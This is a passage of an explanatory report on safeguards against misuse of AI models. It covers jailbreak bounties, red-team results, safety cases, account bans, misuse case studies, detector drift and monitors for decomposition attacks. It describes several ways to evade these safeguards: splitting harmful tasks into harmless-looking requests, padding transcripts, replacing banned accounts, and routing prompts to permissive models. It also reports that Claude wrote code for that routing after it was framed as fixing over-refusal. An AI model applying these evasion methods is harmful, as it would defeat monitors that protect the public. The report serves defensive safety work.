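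Even these figures probably understate the uncertainty. A skilled participant who finds one vulnerability may find several related ones, so the discoveries are not fully independent. Before testing the cascade and the production system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with rubrics, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They paid more for attacks that worked on most questions than for narrower ones, with a 5% bonus for each additional answer that had at least three-quarters of the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Better information and higher pay should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems. The new questions could have shifted the results either way.

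### Why discovery times are hard to compare

The researchers also asked participants how long each successful attack had taken to develop. Four attacks got answers to all eight questions from the system with separate classifiers, and they took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No attack from the bounty got all eight answers from either of the two later systems, the cascade and the production system. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours.

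The four systems therefore rank differently by time than by discovery rate. The exchange classifier's 100 hours come from a single attack. Its other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours, because the researchers report the production system's 30 hours as the longest minimum time among the four.

These times also describe only the people who succeeded. Together, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and one of them found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. The group's total is more relevant to a developer mainly worried about average participants, while the finder's 30 hours is more relevant to one worried about the most talented attackers.

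Attackers outside the bounty may be even more skilled than its participants. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries. This is direct evidence that a large campaign with high rewards can miss attacks that a few specialists can find, and it should lower confidence in the similar result for the production system.

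### Tests by governments and independent groups

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and they can test several companies' systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank UK AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but their paper gives no separate results for these tests.

UK AISI has published results for systems from different companies without naming the systems. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

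The time needed to jailbreak a model increased sharply in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

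Two tests are weak evidence of a general trend. AISI also found large differences between recent models from different companies, so part of the 40-fold increase may reflect differences between developers rather than release dates. Progress was much slower outside biology, and some models answered harmful requests in those other areas without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, were also quick to break because users can remove the refusal training and switch off any monitors.

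More capable models did not seem to be safer by default. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards.

Hours of human work are also becoming a less stable measure of robustness as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

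Results for models released in 2026 are mixed. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious question OpenAI supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent.

Anthropic reported a better result for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, released in June. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that the US government, UK AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on them before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a notable change, because AISI had previously broken every system it tested. But the claim is the developer's summary of other people's tests, and the total hours are weak evidence of the testers'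 skill, tools or access. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some independent support. None of its combinations of known techniques was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though those tests were not adaptive.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the firm Trajectory Labs attacked the model's cyber safeguards. The firm's red-teamers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required them to reproduce a working exploit for a publicly documented software flaw inside an isolated test environment. They found no universal jailbreak and did not complete any exploit using Fable 5.1 alone.

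A test of this size could easily miss a rare vulnerability. If testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in Fable 5.1 at the same rate per request as in Anthropic's old separate classifiers, they would expect to find only 0.12 in 6,500 requests and would have an 89% chance of finding none. The comparison is rough because the subject, tasks and testers were different, and professional red-teamers may find more per request. Still, the test is much better evidence that Fable 5.1 has no easily found jailbreaks than that it has no difficult ones.

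Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that one involved finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the red-teamers had split the task into defensive or educational requests, each of which the rules also allow. A count of jailbreaks would leave out these ten, even though the red-teamers had obtained pieces of a forbidden task.

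Anthropic also runs an automated test in which a model without refusal training acts as the attacker. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A program checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as moving data out of a simulated network. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. The test covers only the strategies the attacking model can devise.

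To decide how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic considers four things:

- how much it adds to what the attacker could already do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works on;
- how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, and it works on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that only experts could find might therefore not qualify as critical. In a separate post about Fable 5, Anthropic argued that a shared severity scale would help companies and governments compare findings. It has started to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google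 and other partners.

For GPT-6 Astra, the most detailed jailbreak results come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also describes tests against automated attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving harmful help in all $n$. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests, even though OpenAI had not trained it against those attackers.

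The jailbreak tests in the system card cover the model without the classifiers that protect it in use, so they measure only one layer. Testers need to attack layered safeguards as a whole. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) argues that results for separate layers can give a misleading picture of the combined system.

### From test results to a safety case

A developer has to use such results to decide whether to release a model. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses that estimate to calculate how much the safeguards reduce the expected harm.

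OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's leadership drew on an internal report about Astra's safeguards when deciding that they were sufficient for release. OpenAI published only a summary, partly because the full report could help attackers, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

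A simplified safety case for biological weapons might rest on four premises:

1. Someone without expert training needs many detailed, correct answers to build a weapon.
2. That person can get enough of them from the protected model only with a universal jailbreak.
3. Finding such a jailbreak takes more skill, time or money than likely attackers have.
4. If someone finds one anyway, the developer discovers and stops its use before the attacker finishes.

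OpenAI is less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Sharma and colleagues make the same argument with a simple model of a multi-step project. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude when a project has many steps.

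The result depends heavily on the value of a partial answer. If a partial answer is useless, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

If a partial answer is enough half the time, the chance of success at each step rises to 80%, and the chance of completing all ten becomes

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

One assumption that the bounty did not test thus changes the answer by a factor of about 18. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on similar ones. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

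The assumption that an attacker needs many answers is harder to defend in cyber security. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If safeguards fail, an attacker could then do in a single session what once required many questions and answers. OpenAI prioritizes jailbreaks that attackers can reuse broadly, but it also tracks narrow failures that would allow an important step in a severe attack.

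Attackers may not need a universal jailbreak, because several narrow ones can replace it if people pool them. In the first bounty, at least four reports answered even the hardest question at half the detail of an unprotected model. No report covered all ten questions, but someone with every participant's attacks could have answered them all at that level of detail. Attackers may not need any jailbreak if they can split the task into permitted requests, as Trajectory Labs' red-teamers did in part. Evidence that jailbreaks are difficult does not address this method, which OpenAI includes in its threat model for cyber attacks.

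The estimate of an attacker's costs is where red-teaming results enter the argument most directly, and small counts make it very uncertain. Suppose someone sends 10,000 queries to a system with the production system's measured discovery rate. The chance of finding at least one high-risk vulnerability is

$$1-e^{-10 \times 0.00505} \approx 5\%$$

At the ends of the 95% interval, the chance would be about 0.1% and 25%. A safety case should use a figure near the upper end, much as OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in practice. More testing would narrow the interval, but it would still apply only to people like the participants. The experts who broke the cascade were outside that group, and a state or a well-funded criminal organisation may value a jailbreak at far more than $35,000.

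The time needed to discover a jailbreak also matters less after someone publishes it, because others can copy what may have taken the first finder 30 hours. AISI's ten-minute result shows how quickly an expert can use a publicly known technique that the developer has not fixed. An estimate of an attacker's effort should therefore account for how fast jailbreaks spread, which red-teaming hours do not measure.

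Even a sound safety case is valid only for a limited time. Developers can build models of a given capability more cheaply each year, and some of those models will have weak safeguards or none. AISI therefore describes strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to delay widespread misuse while governments and others prepare. An update to the model, a new tool or a newly published jailbreak can also invalidate the tests behind the safety case. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks that once worked to check that its fixes still hold, but this does not find new jailbreaks.

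A bounty provides almost no evidence for the remaining premise, that the developer will discover a jailbreak in use before an attacker finishes. Participants report successful jailbreaks to collect the reward, whereas a real attacker would keep a jailbreak secret and the developer would have to detect it in the traffic.

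## After a flag: review, account bans and retraining

After a monitor flags possible misuse, software sorts the cases and people investigate the most worrying ones. The provider may then warn the user or close the account, share its findings with other companies or the authorities, and use the case to train its classifiers.

### Summaries of many conversations

An investigator can learn little from a classifier's score, because it reduces an exchange to one number and some harms appear only across many exchanges. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website. That single request looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

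Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic built hierarchical summarisation for this problem when the company released a model that could operate a computer. A language model first condenses each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens about what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so the model can write a report on an account's overall activity. The report assigns the activity to a harm tier and cites the exchanges behind its conclusions. The team uses the tiers to choose cases for human review. A reviewer reads the report first, then the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others.

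The instructions to the summarising model list known harms but also cover anything else that is plainly harmful. This let the system flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms could easily have missed them.

When staff compared summaries with the original exchanges, they judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy, a report on 200 exchanges would include about eight summaries that were too inaccurate, so reviewers have good reason to check the originals. Sumers and colleagues found the account reports reliable in practice but harder to grade. They also tuned the harm tiers against reviewers' verdicts. Those verdicts exist only for reviewed accounts, so they provide little information about harmful accounts that nobody reviewed.

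Anthropic uses a second system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), to look for patterns across many accounts. A model describes the topic of each conversation, and the system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters. A model names each cluster and arranges thousands of them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day would pay about $5,000 a day to process them all, if each were a separate conversation.

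When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use its models, Clio discards small clusters and removes any that contain private information. For safety work, Anthropic turns both filters off, and a few authorised employees can trace a cluster back to its accounts. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. Other clusters led investigators to accounts that used one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and to accounts that resold access to the model. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster, because a cluster can include innocent users with similar requests.

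Clio can also find mistakes in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate conversations for signs of harm from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed were the places to look for classifier mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method cannot find errors that the classifiers and the rating model share.

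Clio works by grouping many similar conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A classifier, a review of the account or an outside tip would have to catch a lone person planning a biological attack. Anthropic says its investigators also look for such tips in places including social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

### The case for catching attackers

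Redwood Research argues that catching and banning users could keep catastrophic misuse rare even if every model can be jailbroken, because the provider has to catch an attacker only once. In its example, a monitor that catches 5% of harmful requests has a 99.4% chance of catching someone who needs 100 of them. The chance falls to 79% for 30 requests and 40% for 10, so the argument depends on how much help an attacker needs. Redwood assumes an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of queries for a biological weapon. It thinks it less likely that a few very good answers, perhaps between 1 and 30, would be dangerous, but says that disagreement over this may be decisive.

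New accounts also have to be costly. At a 5% catch rate, an account gets an average of 19 requests past the monitor before the one that ends it:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

Someone who can replace each banned account would thus get 100 requests through after about five bans. Few people will get that far if each account requires a passport and each ban starts a criminal investigation, but five bans are a minor nuisance if an account requires only an email address. Redwood's proposed biology service would check identities and charge perhaps five times the normal price, and the provider would consider banning close associates of anyone it caught.

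The ban must also take effect before the attacker finishes. Human audits take time, so Redwood suggests pausing access for users who have many queries waiting for review.

Redwood would guard against a jailbreak that gets past the monitor every time by using several monitors that differ in ways an attacker cannot easily predict. Some would be different models, some would read only the prompt or only the answer, and some would read a randomly paraphrased or shortened version. Finding an input that gets past them all should take more attempts than an attacker gets before a ban. Redwood would test this by asking a team of experts in biology and language models to make about 50 varied requests for help with a biological weapon. The safeguards would pass only if the team had a very high probability of being caught.

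### The chikungunya case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers a rare chance to compare this argument with real cases. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its model on Claude's answers without permission.

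In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks. The work concerned the virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, yet the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this combination, although the classifier had blocked all the exchanges connected with the request.

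The investigation led to a platform that gave language model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to get around the regional block, and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what the scientists asked. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service for their own programming, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. They had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

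Anthropic banned all the associated accounts at the end of the investigation, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were back on the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

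The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, they ran a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit papers or other research outputs that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, and Anthropic inferred from these that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The company was still banning the group's accounts when it published the case. It did not name the scientists or their country, and it did not claim that they meant harm.

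Detection worked well in this case. One blocked request exposed a network of dozens of users, much as Redwood hoped a single catch would expose a whole project. The ban achieved less, because the operator could replace the accounts in days. It may have helped push the most sensitive requests to other companies' models, but nobody outside those companies can tell how much those models helped. The case doesn't refute Redwood's argument, which required accounts to be costly, because these were cheap. But it does show that a provider cannot assume accounts on its ordinary service are costly.

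### When accounts are cheap

Attempts to copy Claude's abilities suggest how cheap accounts can be in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three Chinese AI companies. Each account averaged nearly 670 exchanges, more than the hundreds of queries that Redwood allows for a weapons project. The comparison somewhat overstates the attackers' prospects, since most of these exchanges probably looked like ordinary programming or reasoning tasks, which are harder to recognise as misuse than questions about pathogens. Anthropic's September report describes banning a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that served the Chinese company Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

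Cheap accounts also weaken Redwood's defence against jailbreaks, which relies on attackers running out of attempts. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Bans should prevent this kind of trial and error, although a weapons project might attract attention sooner.

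Identity checks make accounts harder to get. Anthropic can now require them when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But a criminal can steal access from a customer who has already passed the check. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key, the credential software uses to call the model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*, another criminal tried for four days to steal such keys from roughly 30 AI companies, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

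Several biological cases also conflict with the assumption that every request carries some independent chance of being caught. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If each had carried a 5% chance of detection, the researcher would almost certainly have been caught on the first day. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, but the researcher could still use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited, mostly clerical help. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference because Anthropic had aimed its classifier at known weapons with catastrophic potential, not at new compounds that might become medicines. Repeating a request does not make detection more likely if the classifier isn't designed to detect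 that kind of request.

Speed was also a problem in another case, where a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It concerned weakening the virus, and the classifiers let it through. A human auditor could have closed the account the next day, but the customer would already have had the draft.

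Banning an account also doesn't disable finished software that runs without the banned model. One subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban stopped further development with Claude but left the platform working. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had built a simulation toolkit that works offline. The group had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts.

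Bans still have some value in these cases because they interrupt the operators' work, force them to rebuild their access and give investigators material for better detectors. After the weapons cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. In biology it went further, concluding that providers should offer the most advanced capabilities only to vetted users and keep enough data to identify misuse afterwards. This is close to Redwood's original proposal.

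### What banned accounts reveal

Investigators have limited time, so they need to know which flagged accounts to examine first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

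The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential damage. Security teams often multiply such factors, which makes the score zero if one is missing. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still score high, and investigators would look at it before there was a victim.

Two familiar signs of a dangerous attacker, the number of techniques used and technical skill, were only weakly related to an account's risk score. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, and skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. An espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts, but scored the maximum of 100. A better sign was lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised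 computer to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and they averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Their average is higher partly because the scoring gives more weight to such activities. Anthropic has used the findings to extend its classifiers and probes to behaviour associated with high scores.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in what attackers do, but say better detection may have contributed. With the same true mix of attackers, the share would have risen this much if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others, an improvement that is not implausible. The study also includes only banned accounts with enough recorded detail to map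 onto the catalogue, and those may differ from the rest.

All evidence from bans has this problem. If $M$ accounts misuse a model and the provider catches a share $r$ of them, it sees

$$D = rM$$

Readers of a report that gives only $D$ cannot tell whether misuse is rare or detection is poor. If bans rise, $r$ may have risen, or $M$ may have. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than its other models. Attackers may have avoided those models, as the Chinese company Zhipu did after the safeguards spoiled its attempts to copy Fable's cyber skills. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if a few skilled attackers had escaped notice. Anthropic also selected the cases it published, and describes them as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

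Sometimes there are no flags because the detector has a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected the company's assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons.

A provider can learn something about undetected misuse by reviewing traffic that nobody flagged, and Redwood Research suggests auditing some queries at random. Very rare misuse requires a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, reviewers would need to read about 3 million conversations and find no harmful ones. A model could review them at a modest price, but the result would then depend on how often the model misses harm.

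### How detectors go out of date

A detector learns from the attacks its developer knew about during training, but attackers keep finding new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly detectors get worse as attacks change. Its data cover February to December 2023 and contain about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. The harmless prompts are real requests from WildChat.

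Most of the jailbreaks simulate real traffic. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where people voted on which ones worked. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those with many or quickly rising votes, and added a harmful question to each, which produced about 3,000 prompts. They collected the other 900 from forums and similar sites and checked them manually.

They trained a detector, based on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector every week on newly labelled prompts, but people would have to label them. Piet and colleagues instead let the detector label each week's prompts itself, then retrained it on those labels together with the earlier data. Over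 the whole period, this worked as well as retraining with correct labels:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training works when attacks change slowly. If this week's jailbreaks resemble last week's, the detector labels most of them correctly and learns their new features before they change again. The detector also has to be accurate at the start. When the researchers labelled only the first week of data and retrained monthly, self-training barely helped. The detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 95.5% without retraining.

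Self-training did not help every type of detector. When Piet and colleagues trained only a classification layer on top of a frozen model, self-training reduced the share of jailbreaks caught from 96.4% to 95.6%, while retraining with correct labels raised it to 99.9%. Probes also leave the underlying model unchanged, so providers that rely on them may need human labels to keep them up to date, though the study did not test probes.

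The rate of decay in 2023 may be a poor guide to the rate now. The 3,000 prompts came from only 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, which makes later copies easier to recognise. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design jailbreaks to evade it. When they tested prompts from two automated attack methods that were not in the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one method and 14% for the other. Self-training could make this failure worse, because the detector would label the new attacks harmless and then learn from those labels.

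### Responding to a new jailbreak

To find unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks. If a model's answer appears harmful, another model separates the prompt into the harmful question and the text around it. The system then combines that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the new prompts to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a reusable jailbreak.

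This system caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods, several times as many as the self-trained detector. On the main data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers. But its false positive rate was 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day for the hypothetical provider with 10 million daily exchanges. Piet and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a source of leads for analysts, who could add confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data. The system looks only for jailbreaks that work on many questions, so it would miss one written for a single purpose.

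Redwood Research had proposed a similar cycle for jailbreaks that become public. An automated system would read the forums where people share them, test each new one, and generate training examples for the classifiers. A person would approve each classifier update before it went into use. The provider would also search recent queries for anything resembling the jailbreak, since somebody may have used it before the update.

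Each step prolongs the time the jailbreak works, and an attacker who keeps it private delays the first step indefinitely. Automatic updates also make the classifiers vulnerable to data poisoning. Someone could post fake jailbreaks that resemble ordinary requests, so that the classifiers learn to block harmless users, or try to teach them that a real attack is safe. Redwood therefore wants the system tested against such poisoning.

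Besides retraining the model, a developer can respond to misuse by changing the product. Anthropic found that people were editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, so with Claude Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before that reasoning. A restriction like this does not depend on a classifier recognising each new version of the attack, but it can be used only where legitimate customers do not need the feature it removes.

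## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps within one conversation

In a decomposition attack, a user tries to get forbidden help without a jailbreak by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The model may carry out every request, because no single one gives it a reason to refuse or gives a classifier anything to flag.

### Why reading one message at a time fails

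Pramod and colleagues define the attack formally. Let $h$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the requests, and read $\models$ as "is enough to achieve". Then

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

Together the requests achieve the goal, but none of them does so alone. Individual requests can still be harmful in a lesser way. For example, a thief who wants a company's financial records may have to ask the model to log in with a stolen password. The hardest version of the attack uses only requests that harmless users also send.

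A monitor that scores each message separately cannot catch a harmful task split into requests that harmless users also send. Identical requests get identical scores, so any threshold low enough to flag one of the attacker's requests will also flag every harmless user who sends the same one.

A monitor that remembers earlier requests can do much better. Suppose that one conversation in a million is an attack, and that the attacker always sends the same set of requests. Suppose also that a harmless conversation contains any given one of those requests with probability $c$, independently of the others. If $p$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, the chance that a conversation containing $j$ of the requests is an attack is

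$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,c^{\,j}}$$

With $c$ at 1%, one request raises the chance to 0.01%, two raise it to 1%, three to 50% and four to 99%. In practice, evidence builds up more slowly because a harmless user's requests are not independent. A chemistry student who asks about one stage of a process will probably ask about the next, and the monitor has to distinguish that student from an attacker.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real case, the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts. The campaign used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the attackers broke a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks and ran these over multiple interactions, which disguised how the steps fitted together.

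### Monitors with a memory

A stateful monitor stores earlier requests and uses them to assess new ones. The simplest kind stores the whole conversation and checks it again after each new message. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories that users build image by image, recommends this design. The provider keeps the user's inputs in order and assesses their combined meaning before generating the next image, so it can end the session before it produces the harmful one. *THRD* (2026) uses two components. One assesses whether the conversation so far is progressing towards a harmful goal, and the other assesses whether the new answer could help someone do harm.

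Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed an influential way to monitor for these split-up tasks in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, and built a dataset called DecomposedHarm. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the part about AI agents has 582 harmful tasks and 583 ordinary tasks with the same structure. The harmful tasks were adapted from an older benchmark and split into seemingly harmless requests, which people checked. Each harmful task has between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, which is the last one in 479 of the 582 tasks.

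The sequential monitor is a general language model with a prompt. Each time the user or a tool adds a message, the monitor reads all user and tool messages so far, but not the assistant's replies, and estimates the probability that the messages serve a harmful goal. Chen and colleagues wrote nine prompts for it. One has the monitor list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and estimate a probability of harm for each, and the highest probability becomes the score.

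Pramod and colleagues reran all nine prompts with Gemma 4, an open model from Google. With the plainest prompt, the monitor caught 94.4% of harmful transcripts at a false positive rate of no more than 10%. Prompts with worked examples did worse because they led the model to give its top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless transcripts, so no threshold kept false positives within the limit.

The main drawback of rereading is its cost. If a conversation has $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes $N\ell$ tokens. One that rereads everything after each message processes

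$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + N\ell = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\ell$$

For a conversation of 30 messages, about the average length of Pramod and colleagues' harmful transcripts, this is 15.5 times as much. A provider can lower the cost by scoring only some messages or by using a smaller model. Chen and colleagues reported that sequential monitors still work well with cheap models, and the Oxford results are largely consistent with this. Pramod and colleagues' whole-conversation monitor caught 97% of attacks with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 88% with a 2-billion-parameter one.

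An attacker can also hide the pattern by mixing in unrelated requests. Chen and colleagues found that this made attacks harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested it by adding a harmless request between consecutive harmful steps with a probability of one half. At this rate, the padding lowered recall by only one to five percentage points, but it lengthened the average harmful transcript from about 30 messages to 42. By the formula above, that nearly doubles what the monitor has to read if messages stay the same length.

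### What happens in long conversations

A determined attacker could add far more padding. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how long transcripts affect a monitor. The monitor checks an agent that may be working against its user, rather than a user who misuses a model, but the task is similar. The agent has to read a woman's emails, work out what she owes her friends and pay them. In one kind of violation, the agent avoids a prohibited transfer of $9,500 by making three payments of $3,100 among ordinary messages, which also splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps.

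The researchers lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens, often by adding irrelevant email and file searches, and placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end. Each bad transcript had a harmless counterpart that differed only in the violation. A monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the suspicion gap:

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

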